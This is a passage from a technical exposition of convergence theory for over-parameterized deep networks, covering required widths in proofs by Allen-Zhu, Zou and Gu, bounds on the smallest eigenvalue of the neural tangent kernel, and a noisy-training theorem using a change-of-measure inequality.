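| Width | Standard deviation of the squared norm | Range that holds about 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.33 to 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.07 | 0.87 to 1.15 |

The ranges use a normal approximation for the logarithm of the squared norm, which is a sum of 50 independent terms. If the width is 50, equal to the depth, the squared norm has a standard deviation of about 11 and a median of about 0.08. The signal nearly vanishes in most draws, and a few very large values keep the mean at 1.

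The training proof needs every hidden vector of every example to have length close to 1. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that all the lengths lie between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with failure probability at most of order

$$nL\,e^{-c\,m\varepsilon^2/L}$$

for some constant $c>0$. The exponent again contains the width divided by the depth. The factor $nL$ comes from a union bound and enters the required width only through a logarithm. For 1,000 examples, 50 layers, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a failure probability of 1%, the normal approximation suggests a width of about 180,000.

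*Gradient descent optimizes over-parameterized deep ReLU networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler proof, but the required width grows faster with depth, as $L^2\log(nL/\delta)$. The proof bounds the error at each layer and adds up the bounds as if none of the errors cancelled. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use the fact that independent errors partly cancel, which replaces $L^2$ with $L$.

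### Depth relative to width at the start of training

Hanin and Rolnick study the same fluctuations for layers of different widths $m_1,\dots,m_L$. They prove that the variance of the squared norm, divided by the width so that layers are comparable, grows exponentially with

$$\frac1{m_1}+\frac1{m_2}+\dots+\frac1{m_L}.$$

When all the widths equal $m$, the sum is $L/m$, so the width must increase in proportion to the depth to keep the fluctuations from growing.

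To test whether this affects training, they compared narrow networks on handwritten digits and counted the passes over the data needed to reach 20% test accuracy, where guessing gives about 10%. Some networks had equal numbers of layers of width 30 and width 10, in three different orders. Others had a constant width of 15, which gives the same sum of reciprocal widths because $1/30+1/10=2/15$. At each depth, all four kinds needed about the same number of passes. Networks with a constant width of 20, which have a smaller sum, needed fewer at every depth. Each result averages 100 random starts.

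The exact formula is consistent with this ordering. Two layers of widths 30 and 10 multiply the second moment of the squared norm by 1.75, two layers of width 15 by 1.78, and two layers of width 20 by 1.56.

The experiment is good evidence that the sum predicts how soon learning begins, but it does not show why. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that the size of the signal distorts the updates, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal entering it. Weights in a layer with a tiny signal barely move from their random starting values, while those in a layer with a huge signal jump to values that are nearly as arbitrary.

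Residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, avoid the problem. Hanin and Rolnick prove that if the scales of the corrections have a bounded sum, the mean and variance of the squared norm stay bounded at any depth, so the network does not have to get wider as it gets deeper.

### The conditions and their probabilities

Stable norms are one of several conditions in the proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues. The table omits constants, including those in the exponents. The distance $\tau$ is the furthest any weight matrix may move from its initial value in operator norm.

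| Condition | Failure probability | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Every hidden vector has length within $\varepsilon$ of 1 | $nL\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/L}$ | In the proofs of all the conditions below |
| No run of consecutive layers stretches a vector by more than order $\sqrt L$ | $e^{-m/L}$ | To bound how far a change in one layer spreads |
| Hidden vectors of different examples stay at least about $\varphi/2$ apart | $e^{-\varphi^6m/L}$ | To bound the gradient from below |
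| The gradient is large whenever the errors are large | $e^{-\varphi m/n}$ | To show that each step reduces the loss |
| No movement within $\tau$ flips more than order $m\tau^{2/3}L$ gates in a layer, for any example | $e^{-m\tau^{2/3}L}$ | To keep the gradient bound valid during training |
| The starting loss is at most of order $n\log^2m$ | $e^{-\log^2m}$ | To limit how far the weights move |

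At the widths the theorem requires, the last condition is the likeliest to fail, and it sets the theorem's overall failure probability.

The second condition keeps the required width from growing exponentially with depth. Any *fixed* vector keeps roughly its length through all the layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues extend this to all vectors at once by cutting each vector into about $L$ pieces with few nonzero entries, which loosens the bound by a factor of $\sqrt L$. A single random layer can stretch some vector by a factor of about 2, so multiplying the worst cases would give a bound of $2^L$. That bound is too loose because the direction that one layer stretches most is unlikely to be the one that the next layer stretches most.

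**Separation.** ReLU layers tend to draw vectors together. Two hidden vectors a short distance $\varphi$ apart may lose a share of order $\varphi$ of their squared distance at each layer. Over $L$ layers the loss stays small only if $\varphi$ is below a constant divided by $L$. The proof assumes this bound, which is harmless because one can always use a smaller $\varphi$ than the data allow. The random errors in the lengths must also be small compared with the loss per layer, $\varphi^2\cdot\varphi=\varphi^3$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to order $\varphi^3$ in the norm condition produces the $\varphi^6$ in the exponent.

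The gradients of different examples could cancel even when the errors are large. Allen-Zhu and colleagues rule this out with an idea from Li and Liang's earlier work on two-layer networks. They take the example with the largest error and find neurons in the last hidden layer whose input is almost zero on that example but safely away from zero on all the others. The separation condition ensures that a share of order $\varphi/n$ of the neurons have this property.

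Now set aside a small part of the randomness in such a neuron's weights. That part alone decides whether the gate is on for the chosen example, and it can't change the neuron's other gates. With the gate on, the neuron's gradient contains the chosen example's contribution, and with the gate off it does not. The other contributions are the same in both cases, so they cannot cancel the gradient in both. At least one of the two gradients must be large, and each case has probability one half. With the loss $F=\frac12\sum_i(u_i-y_i)^2$, this leads to

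$$\|\nabla F\|^2\ \ge\ \text{a constant}\times\frac{\varphi\,m}{n^2}\,F .$$

One factor of $n$ comes from the small share of useful neurons, and the other from using only the largest error, which may account for as little as $1/n$ of the loss. The argument works for one fixed error vector, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues apply it to a fine grid of possible error vectors to cover whatever errors arise during training.

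**The gates.** As in the two-layer proof, the bound has to hold for every nearby set of weights. But that proof limited how far each neuron's weights moved, while this one limits only how far each weight matrix moves as a whole. A movement of size $\tau$ changes the layer's $m$ inputs by a vector of length at most about $\tau$, and most of that change may fall on a few neurons.

To count the flips, we fix a threshold $\xi$. The neurons' inputs have typical size $1/\sqrt m$, so by anti-concentration about $m\cdot\xi\sqrt m$ neurons start with inputs within $\xi$ of zero. Any other neuron flips only if its input changes by more than $\xi$, and at most $\tau^2/\xi^2$ inputs can change that much. Both counts equal $m\tau^{2/3}$ when $\xi=\tau^{2/3}/\sqrt m$. Changes passed on from earlier layers add the factor $L$ in the table.

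For $\tau=0.001$, ignoring constants and the factor $L$, the bound allows 1% of the gates to flip. The exponent $2/3$ cannot be improved for arbitrary weight changes, because a change aimed at the neurons nearest to zero flips a share of the gates of order $\tau^{2/3}$. The proof allows for such changes, although nothing suggests that gradient descent makes them.

### Where the 24th power comes from

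The theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires a width of order

$$\frac{n^{24}L^{12}}{\varphi^8},$$

up to logarithms. The power of $n$ follows from comparing how far the weights may move with how far they might move.

A step of size $\eta$ reduces the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla F\|^2$, minus the damage done by gate flips. That damage grows with the square root of the share of flipped gates, and so with $\tau^{1/3}$. It is at most of order

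$$\eta\,\tau^{1/3}L^2\sqrt{nmF}\;\|\nabla F\| .$$

Allen-Zhu and colleagues replace $\|\nabla F\|$ here by its upper bound, which is of order $\sqrt{nmF}$. The damage is then at most $\eta\,\tau^{1/3}L^2nmF$, while the guaranteed reduction is $\eta\varphi mF/n^2$. For the reduction to win, $\tau^{1/3}$ must be below $\varphi/(n^3L^2)$, and therefore

$$\tau\ \le\ \frac{\varphi^3}{n^9L^6}.$$

The weights might move a distance of order $n^3/(\varphi\sqrt m)$, which is their greatest speed at the start, about $\sqrt{nm\cdot n}$, multiplied by the time the loss takes to shrink, about $n^2/(\varphi m)$. This distance fits inside the permitted radius only if $\sqrt m$ exceeds $n^{12}L^6/\varphi^4$, and squaring this bound gives the width the theorem requires.

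The cube root makes the power so large, because any factor in the limit on $\tau^{1/3}$ is cubed in the radius and raised to the sixth power in the width. The $n^3$ in that limit contributes $n^{18}$ to the width, and the $n^3$ in the distance contributes the remaining $n^6$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that most of the polynomial comes from the ReLU's lack of smoothness, and that they left out known improvements to keep the proof simple.

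### What later proofs changed

Zou and colleagues keep the gradient itself in the flip term instead of replacing it with an upper bound. One factor of $\|\nabla F\|$ then cancels, which raises the limit on $\tau^{1/3}$ from order $\varphi/n^3$ to its square root, $\varphi^{1/2}/n^{3/2}$. They also bound the distance more sharply, because the starting loss limits the sum of the squared gradients over all steps.

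Their theorem covers binary classification and requires only inputs with *different* labels to be a distance $\varphi$ apart. This assumption is more realistic, because training sets often contain near-copies of the same image, but the result depends on a higher power of the depth.

Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, return to squared loss and make two further changes. They look for useful neurons near the threshold of every example, instead of only the one with the largest error, which improves the lower bound on the squared gradient by a factor of $n$. They also show that the length of each step is at most a constant times the drop in the square root of the loss. Adding up these drops bounds the length of the whole path, as in the proof of the Jacobian inequality for smooth networks.

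| Proof | Permitted radius | Distance the weights might move | Required width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | $\varphi^3/(n^9L^6)$ | $n^3/(\varphi\sqrt m)$ | $n^{24}L^{12}/\varphi^8$ |
| Zou and colleagues | $\varphi^{3/2}/(n^{9/2}L^8)$ | $n^{5/2}/\sqrt{\varphi m}$ | $n^{14}L^{16}/\varphi^4$ |
| Zou and Gu | $\varphi^{3/2}/(n^3L^6)$ | $n/\sqrt{\varphi m}$ | $n^8L^{12}/\varphi^4$ |

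For 1,000 examples, 10 layers and $\varphi=0.1$, the three proofs require widths of $10^{92}$, $10^{62}$ and $10^{40}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The network and its random initialisation are essentially the same in all three. The reduction of 52 orders of magnitude comes from a tighter analysis in the deterministic half of the proof and a stronger gradient bound.

Zou and Gu also compare their result with the two-layer theorem of Du and colleagues, which requires width $n^6/\lambda_0^4$. In the worst case, $\lambda_0$ can be as small as order $\varphi/n^2$, and this width becomes $n^{14}/\varphi^4$, compared with $n^8/\varphi^4$ in Zou and Gu's theorem. For well-spread inputs, where $\lambda_0$ is close to a constant, the older theorem requires less width.

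The measured effects of width are in the direction the theory predicts. Zou and colleagues trained networks with 15 hidden layers to distinguish two handwritten digits (about 9,900 images) and, separately, cats from ships (about 7,900 photographs). With a small fixed step size, wider networks trained faster, their weights moved less and a smaller share of their gates flipped, as in Du and colleagues' two-layer experiment.

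Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that practical training often leaves the tiny region their proof covers. They therefore trained a 32-layer residual network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and plotted the loss around six points on its training path. The gradient was still large enough to reduce the loss, and the loss looked fairly smooth in the two directions they plotted. So the properties proved near the initial weights may hold over a much larger region, for reasons the proof does not capture.

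### Tighter control of derivatives

*High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2026) gives tighter bounds on random deep networks at the start of training. It studies how fast the output of a tanh network can change with its input, when the hidden weights have variance $1/m$ and the inputs fill the cube $[0,1]^d$.

Multiplying the layers' operator norms again gives a useless bound of about $2^L$, or $10^{15}$ at depth 50. Dick and colleagues get a better bound by considering only the directions in which the signal at each layer moves when the input changes slightly. Each direction depends on the earlier layers but is independent of the next layer's weights, which therefore stretch it very little. A finite grid of directions covers all the inputs in the cube. If the width is at least of order $L^3d^2$, up to logarithms,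 each layer stretches the relevant directions by a factor of at most about $1+1/L$, so the product over $L$ layers is at most a constant.

With high probability, then, the first derivatives stay below a depth-independent bound at every point of the cube simultaneously. Mixed derivatives of order $q$, taken with respect to $q$ different input coordinates, grow no faster than $L^{q-1}$. Covering a whole cube of inputs takes more width than covering $n$ training examples. For 50 layers and 10 input dimensions, $L^3d^2$ is already 12.5 million. The theorem gives only upper bounds, so it does not rule out derivatives that shrink towards zero with depth, and a training proof would still need a lower bound on the gradient.

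## Deep networks: the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel

Allen-Zhu and colleagues needed a special argument about neurons near their thresholds to show that the gradient is large whenever the errors are large. The tangent kernel gives the same condition in one line. With the loss $F=\frac12\|y-u\|^2$ and the Jacobian $J$, the gradient is $-J^\top(y-u)$, so

$$\|\nabla F\|^2=(y-u)^\top H\,(y-u)\ \ge\ 2\,\lambda_{\min}(H)\,F .$$

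This inequality holds for every vector of errors. In the two-layer proofs, the same eigenvalue also sets the rate of training, limits how far the weights travel and determines how much the kernel may change. A lower bound on $\lambda_{\min}(H(0))$ is therefore a large part of the good event. For deep networks, early convergence proofs often assumed that this eigenvalue was positive.

*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020) proves a bound for deep ReLU networks that requires only one layer to be wide. The network has $L$ weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, hidden layers of widths $m_1,\dots,m_{L-1}$ and a single output. All the weights start as independent Gaussians, and the kernel includes the gradients with respect to all of them.

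### From the kernel to the features of one layer

Let $h_k(x)$ be the vector of activations in layer $k$ on input $x$, with $h_0(x)=x$. The derivative of the output with respect to one entry of $W_{k+1}$ is a product of two numbers. One is an activation in layer $k$, and the other measures how strongly the output depends on a neuron in layer $k+1$. Write $b_{k+1}(x)$ for the vector of these dependencies. The inner product of the derivatives for two inputs then factorises, and the kernel is

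$$H_{ij}=\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\big(h_k(x_i)\cdot h_k(x_j)\big)\,\big(b_{k+1}(x_i)\cdot b_{k+1}(x_j)\big).$$

Each term of the sum is an entrywise product of two matrices of inner products. For such products, an inequality that Issai Schur proved in 1911 gives

$$\lambda_{\min}(P\circ Q)\ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}(P)\,\min_i Q_{ii},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Take $P=\Phi_k\Phi_k^\top$, where $\Phi_k$ is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors $h_k(x_i)$. The diagonal entries of $Q$ are the squared lengths of the vectors $b_{k+1}(x_i)$, and the control of norms through the layers keeps these in range. No term in the sum has a negative eigenvalue, so a lower bound for a single layer is enough. The problem is now to show that the feature matrix of one layer has no small singular value.

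This reduction requires a hidden layer with at least $n$ neurons. The matrix $\Phi_k\Phi_k^\top$ has rank at most $m_k$, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero if the layer has fewer neurons than there are training examples. The kernel itself can be invertible in a narrower network, because the entrywise product of two low-rank matrices can have a much higher rank than either.

### Bounding the expectation through the nonlinearity

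Suppose that the first hidden layer is the wide one, that the inputs have length 1, and that each weight in $W_1$ has variance 1. The mean of $\Phi_1\Phi_1^\top$ is $m_1G$, where

$$G_{ij}=E\big[\sigma(w\cdot x_i)\,\sigma(w\cdot x_j)\big]$$

for a standard Gaussian vector $w$. The two numbers $w\cdot x_i$ and $w\cdot x_j$ are Gaussians with correlation $\rho_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$. Any reasonable activation function is a sum of *Hermite polynomials*, a family of polynomials, one of each degree, that are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution. If $\mu_r$ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree $r$, then

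$$G_{ij}=\sum_{r=0}^{\infty}\mu_r^2\,\rho_{ij}^{\,r}.$$

For every $r$, the matrix with entries $\rho_{ij}^{\,r}$ has no negative eigenvalue, so we may keep one term and drop the others. A high power helps because it leaves the ones on the diagonal alone and shrinks everything else. *Gershgorin's theorem* bounds the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix from below by the diagonal entry minus the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, for the worst row. Hence

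$$\lambda_{\min}(G)\ \ge\ \mu_r^2\,\Big(1-(n-1)\max_{i\ne j}|\rho_{ij}|^r\Big).$$

For example, 1,000 random inputs in 3,000 dimensions have pairwise inner products of at most 0.1 in absolute value with a probability of about 98%. For such inputs, the bound with $r=2$ is negative, because the off-diagonal entries in each row can sum to $999\times0.01$, or almost 10. With $r=4$ they sum to at most about 0.1. For the ReLU, $\mu_4^2\approx0.0066$, so $\lambda_{\min}(G)$ is at least about 0.006.

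Without a nonlinearity, only the $r=1$ term would remain, and its matrix is singular whenever there are more examples than input dimensions. The ReLU's expansion has terms of every even degree, and their squared coefficients decay slowly, roughly as $r^{-5/2}$. If the largest inner product is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the power $r=12$ still gives a positive bound of about 0.0002.

For random data the largest inner product is of order $\sqrt{\log n/d}$. As long as $n$ is at most a fixed power of $d$, a fixed $r is enough, and the bound does not shrink as the training set grows. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the inputs are drawn independently from a distribution with *Lipschitz concentration*, which means that any function that changes slowly with the input stays close to its mean. Gaussian vectors and uniform points on a sphere or a cube have this property.

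The smallest eigenvalue is harder to bound when the wide layer is deeper in the network, because that layer's inputs are the features of the layer before it. ReLU features are never negative, so they tend to point in similar directions. Two orthogonal inputs produce first-layer features with a correlation of about $1/\pi$, or 0.32, however wide the layer is. Applying Gershgorin's theorem would then require a power $r$ that grows with $n$, which would shrink the coefficient $\mu_r^2$. The proof avoids this by subtracting the mean feature vector, which makes the features of different inputs nearly orthogonal again.

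To show this, the proof treats the features as a function of the random input and bounds how fast that function can change. The product of the layers' operator norms is again too large a bound, so Nguyen and colleagues bound the derivative separately for each possible pattern of gates and take a union bound over the patterns. The version published in 2021 had a mistake in the centring step, which they corrected in 2022 without changing the main theorem.

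### Concentration, and the resulting width

What remains is the gap between the mean and one draw of the weights. With the earlier layers fixed, each neuron in the wide layer adds an independent matrix $ss^\top$ to $\Phi_k\Phi_k^\top$, where $s$ lists the neuron's activations on the $n$ inputs. For sums of such matrices, the matrix Chernoff inequality shows that the smallest eigenvalue falls below half of its mean with probability at most

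$$n\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m\,\lambda_{\min}(G)}{8R}\Big),$$

provided no $ss^\top$ has an operator norm above $R$. That norm is the squared length of $s$, which is typically about $n/2$. Gaussian weights put no upper limit on it, so one first cuts off the rare large values, at the price of a logarithm. Nguyen and colleagues reach

$$\lambda_{\min}(\Phi_k\Phi_k^\top)\ \ge\ \tfrac14\,m_k\,\lambda_{\min}(G)$$

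with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the wide layer has order $n\log n\,\log(n/\delta)$ neurons.

Treating the matrix as a whole requires much less width than comparing its entries one by one with their limits. With a known rate of convergence, the entrywise comparison requires order $n^4$ neurons in *every* hidden layer to reach the same conclusion. In the new theorem, the layers after the wide one need only about $\log n$ neurons, while the input dimension and the widths of the earlier layers need only be a small power of $n$. The constants may depend on the depth, which the theorem treats as fixed.

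Nguyen and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the same order for the usual initialisations, so the scaling is correct. They measured the smallest eigenvalue in three-layer networks over 50 draws of the weights. It grew in proportion to the input dimension and, when the first hidden layer had eight neurons per example, in proportion to the number of examples.

A well-conditioned tangent kernel at initialisation does not by itself guarantee that training converges. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is not Lipschitz, so the inequality for smooth networks does not apply, and Nguyen and colleagues leave convergence as an open problem. For smooth activations, Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) prove convergence in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, where the good event consists of two inequalities. Both require the smallest singular value of the first-layer features, $\sigma_{\min}(\Phi_1)$,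 to be large compared with the starting errors and the sizes of the weights.

Under a standard initialisation with inputs of length $\sqrt d$, the more demanding inequality is, up to factors that depend on the depth,

$$\sigma_{\min}(\Phi_1)^2\ \ge\ \|X\|_F\,\|y-u(0)\|\,\|W_1\| .$$

The left side is of order $m_1\lambda_*$, where $\lambda_*$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the mean feature matrix for one neuron. The factors on the right are of order $\sqrt{nd}$, $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt{m_1/d}$, so their product is of order $n\sqrt{m_1}$. The inequality therefore holds once $m_1$ is of order $n^2/\lambda_*^2$. With about $n^2$ neurons, then, the kernel stays well conditioned during training, whereas about $n$ are enough to make it well conditioned at the start.

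### Five bounds side by side

*Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) proves a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue with fewer than $n$ neurons per layer. The condition is on the product of the last two hidden widths, which is the number of weights between those layers. About $\sqrt n$ neurons in each are enough, up to logarithmic factors. No bound can do much better, because the kernel is singular if the network has fewer weights than examples. However, the logarithmic factor is $\log^8 n$, which is about 50 million for 10,000 examples, so the result describes how the width scales with $n$ but doesn't give a practical width.

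*Neural Tangent Kernel at Initialization* (Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues, 2023) treats deep networks with smooth activations. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) drops the assumption that the data are random. It requires only that each input has length 1 and is at least $\varphi$ away from every other input and its negative. The table omits constants and takes several of its entries from a survey of such bounds in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026).

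| Bound | Network | Data | Width | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two layers | Limiting eigenvalue of constant size | $n\log^2n$ | $1/n$ |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | Random, with Lipschitz concentration | $n\log n\log(n/\delta)$ in one layer | $\delta$, plus terms exponentially small in the other widths and the input dimension |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth, layers not widening by more than a constant factor | As above, with $d$ at least of order $\sqrt n$ | Product of the last two widths above $n\log^8n$ | $e^{-\log^2m}$ |
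| Banerjee and colleagues | Deep, smooth | Limiting eigenvalue of constant size | $n\log^2n$ | $1/m$ |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | Any unit inputs at least $\varphi$ apart | $\lVert X\rVert^2d^3\varphi^{-2}\log(n/\delta)$, up to further logarithms | $\delta$ |

The failure probability in the last column matters little for a theorem in which the weights stay near their starting values, because it is then just the share of starts that the theorem does not cover.

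### Near-duplicate inputs

A pair of nearly identical inputs makes the eigenvalue small however the weights fall. For any two inputs,

$$\lambda_{\min}(H)\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\big\|\nabla f(x_i)-\nabla f(x_k)\big\|^2,$$

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. The right side is the value of $v^\top Hv$ for the unit vector $v$ with entries $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ in positions $i$ and $k$.

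In the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues, the gradients for two inputs at a small angle $\theta$ differ mainly in the neurons that are on for one input and off for the other. These neurons make up a share $\theta/\pi$ of the total, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most about $\theta/(2\pi)$. With a smooth activation, neurons don't switch abruptly between on and off, and the gradient difference is proportional to $\theta$. The bound scales with the square of this difference, so moving two inputs ten times closer lowers it a hundredfold for a smooth network, compared with tenfold for a ReLU network.

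More width does not help, since these limits apply to infinitely wide networks too. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that, for a wide enough two-layer ReLU network, the smallest eigenvalue lies with high probability between

$$\Big(1+\frac{d\log(1/\varphi)}{\log d}\Big)^{-3}\varphi^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varphi',$$

up to constants, where $\varphi'$ is the distance between the two closest inputs. If the closest pair is 0.01 apart, the bounds differ by at least a factor of 100. The upper one matches the calculation with gates.

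Karhadkar and colleagues prove their lower bound with *spherical harmonics*, the waves on a sphere that correspond to sines and cosines on a circle, because the argument from Gershgorin's theorem fails in low dimensions. Among any 1,000 points on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, some pair has an inner product above 0.99, so that argument would need a power $r$ approaching 1,000, where $\mu_r^2$ is about $4\times10^{-9}$. One factor of the new bound measures how well waves up to a certain frequency distinguish the $n$ inputs, and it stays large once the waves are short enough to resolve the distance $\varphi$. The other measures how strongly the ReLU responds at that frequency. It shrinks as the frequency rises, so it is smaller when the inputs are close together and shorter waves are needed to distinguish them.

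The dimension of the data determines how close the closest pair is. For $n$ random points on the sphere in $d$ dimensions, the eigenvalue lies between $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bounds for 10,000 points are $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$ in three dimensions, and 0.69 and 0.83 in 101 dimensions. The eigenvalue stays at a constant size as $n$ grows if and only if $d$ is at least of order $\log n$.

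For deep networks, Karhadkar and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\varphi^4$ for fixed $d$. Their upper bound is of order $L$ and does not depend on the distance between inputs. It is loose for near-duplicates, since two identical inputs make the eigenvalue zero at any depth.

The smallest eigenvalue can also overstate the harm from near-duplicates. Nguyen and Mondelli point out that their convergence rate gets worse when two inputs are close, whatever the labels. Yet if two near-copies of a photograph have the same label, their errors are almost equal, and the residual has hardly any component in the slow direction. Zou and colleagues' theorem allows such pairs because it only requires inputs with different labels to be separated. Nguyen and Mondelli say that accounting for labels in a theory of their networks is an open problem.

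### Carrying the event forward through noisy training

Tsipory and colleagues study training in which the weights may leave the neighbourhood of the start. They add random noise to gradient flow, together with a pull towards zero:

$$d\theta_t=-\nabla\ell(\theta_t)\,dt-\frac1\beta\,\Lambda\,\theta_t\,dt+\sqrt{\frac2\beta}\;dB_t .$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the weights, $\ell=\|y-u\|^2/(2n)$ is the average loss, and $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. A larger *inverse temperature* $\beta$ means less noise. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the inverse variances of the Gaussian starting weights.

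This choice of $\Lambda$ matters for the proof. If the loss were zero everywhere, the noise and the pull would balance exactly and the weights would keep their starting distribution $p_0$ for ever. With the loss present, the process has the stationary distribution

$$p_\infty(\theta)=\frac1Z\,e^{-\beta\ell(\theta)}\,p_0(\theta),$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Training therefore moves the weights from $p_0$ towards a reweighted version of $p_0$. Individual weights can travel far, but a property that is extremely rare under $p_0$ can't become common.

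The *change-of-measure inequality* makes this precise. For any function $g\ge0$, any time $t$ and any $\alpha>1$,

$$E\,g(\theta_t)\ \le\ \Big(E\,e^{2(\alpha-1)\beta\ell(\theta_0)}\Big)^{\frac1{2\alpha}}\Big(E\,g(\theta_0)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}} .$$

The right side involves only the starting weights. A short version of the argument goes as follows. Let $p_t$ be the distribution at time $t$. By Hölder's inequality,

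$$E\,g(\theta_t)=\int g\,\frac{p_t}{p_0}\,p_0\ \le\ \Big(\int\Big(\frac{p_t}{p_0}\Big)^{\alpha}p_0\Big)^{\frac1\alpha}\Big(E\,g(\theta_0)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}} .$$

For the first factor, the proof uses a form of the second law of thermodynamics: the process never moves away from its stationary distribution, in the sense that $\int(p_t/p_\infty)^\alpha p_\infty$ never increases. Since $\ell\ge0$, the ratio $p_\infty/p_0$ is at most $1/Z$, and so

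$$\int\Big(\frac{p_t}{p_0}\Big)^{\alpha}p_0\ \le\ Z^{-(\alpha-1)}\int\Big(\frac{p_t}{p_\infty}\Big)^{\alpha}p_\infty\ \le\ Z^{-(\alpha-1)}\int\Big(\frac{p_0}{p_\infty}\Big)^{\alpha}p_\infty=E\,e^{(\alpha-1)\beta\ell(\theta_0)} .$$

Jensen's inequality then gives the stated form.

### Why a failure probability of 1/m is too large

Let $g$ be 1 when the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The inequality becomes

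$$P(\text{bad at time }t)\ \le\ C\;P(\text{bad at the start})^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}},$$

where $C$ is the factor with the exponential. At the start, the average loss is typically of order 1, so $C$ stays moderate only if $(\alpha-1)\beta$ is at most about 1. With $\alpha=1+1/\beta$, the exponent is $1/(\beta+1)$. The inequality therefore takes roughly the $\beta$-th root of the starting failure probability, and $\beta$ has to be at least of order $n$.

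Suppose there are 1,000 examples and $\beta=1{,}000$. If the starting failure probability is $1/m$ with a million neurons per layer, the bound at time $t$ is $C\times0.986$, which is worthless. Reducing it to $C\times0.01$ would require a starting failure probability of about $10^{-2002}$.

Banerjee and colleagues' bound was the closest existing match to the setting, but its failure probability of order $1/m$ rules it out. Tsipory and colleagues tighten that analysis and extend it to other scalings of the weights. In the standard parameterisation, they show that

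$$\lambda_{\min}(H(0))\ \ge\ c\,m\lambda_1\quad\text{fails with probability at most}\quad\exp\!\Big(-\frac{c'\,m\,\lambda_1}{n\ln(n/\lambda_1)}\Big),$$

once $m$ is at least of order $(n/\lambda_1)\ln(n/\lambda_1)\ln n$. The number $\lambda_1$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the mean feature matrix of the first layer, for a single neuron. It depends on the inputs and not on the labels.

With constants and $\lambda_1$ set to 1, 1,000 examples and a million neurons per layer give a failure probability of about $10^{-63}$, compared with $10^{-6}$ before. This is still too large for $\beta=1{,}000$, because its thousandth root is 0.87. But the exponent now grows with the width, so widening the network can make the probability small enough. The width has to exceed $\beta n\ln n$ by a logarithmic factor.

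### The training theorem

The theorem covers networks of constant depth with equal hidden widths $m$ and bounded labels. The activation must be smooth, such as tanh, and bounded in the last hidden layer. Tsipory and colleagues follow the *expected* loss, averaged over the starting weights and the noise. Its rate of change has a descent term and three terms from the noise and the pull towards zero. The descent term is at most $-\frac2n\,E[\ell\,\lambda_{\min}(H)]$. They replace $\lambda_{\min}(H)$ with the threshold $c\,m\lambda_1$ and use the change-of-measure inequality to bound the error from the rare weights where $\lambda_{\min}(H)$ is below it. This only requires averages at each time, so they don't need to show that a whole path stays inside a good region.

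With $\lambda_1$ treated as a constant, the expected loss falls exponentially, at a rate of order $m/n$ in the standard parameterisation, to a floor of order

$$\beta\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{c\,m}{\beta\,n\ln n}\Big)+\frac n\beta$$

for a network with one hidden layer. For deeper networks the last term is $n^2/\beta$. The exponential is the contribution of the bad event, and the other term comes from the noise, which never stops shaking the weights. More noise makes the bad event easier to control and raises the floor. A small constant floor takes $\beta$ of order $n$ and a width of order $n^2$ with one hidden layer, and $\beta$ of order $n^2$ and a width of order $n^3$ in deeper networks, up to logarithms.

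These widths are larger than the $n^{5/3}$ from Song and colleagues and the $n^2$ from Nguyen and Mondelli for noiseless training under the same parameterisation. For 1,000 examples and a target loss of 0.01, again ignoring constants, the exponential term alone requires about 11 billion neurons with one hidden layer and 16 trillion per layer in deeper networks. In return, the theorem lets the weights move freely and gives a convergence rate that does not depend on the noise. Many earlier analyses of such noisy dynamics first prove convergence to the stationary distribution, at a rate that can deteriorate exponentially as $\beta$ grows.

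Tsipory and colleagues argue that the requirement $\beta\ge n$, up to constants, is unavoidable when the labels are arbitrary. An existing theorem bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data by roughly $\sqrt{\beta/n}$ for this kind of training. If $\beta$ grew more slowly than $n$, the gap would vanish for large training sets, and a network that fitted random labels would also predict new ones, which is impossible.

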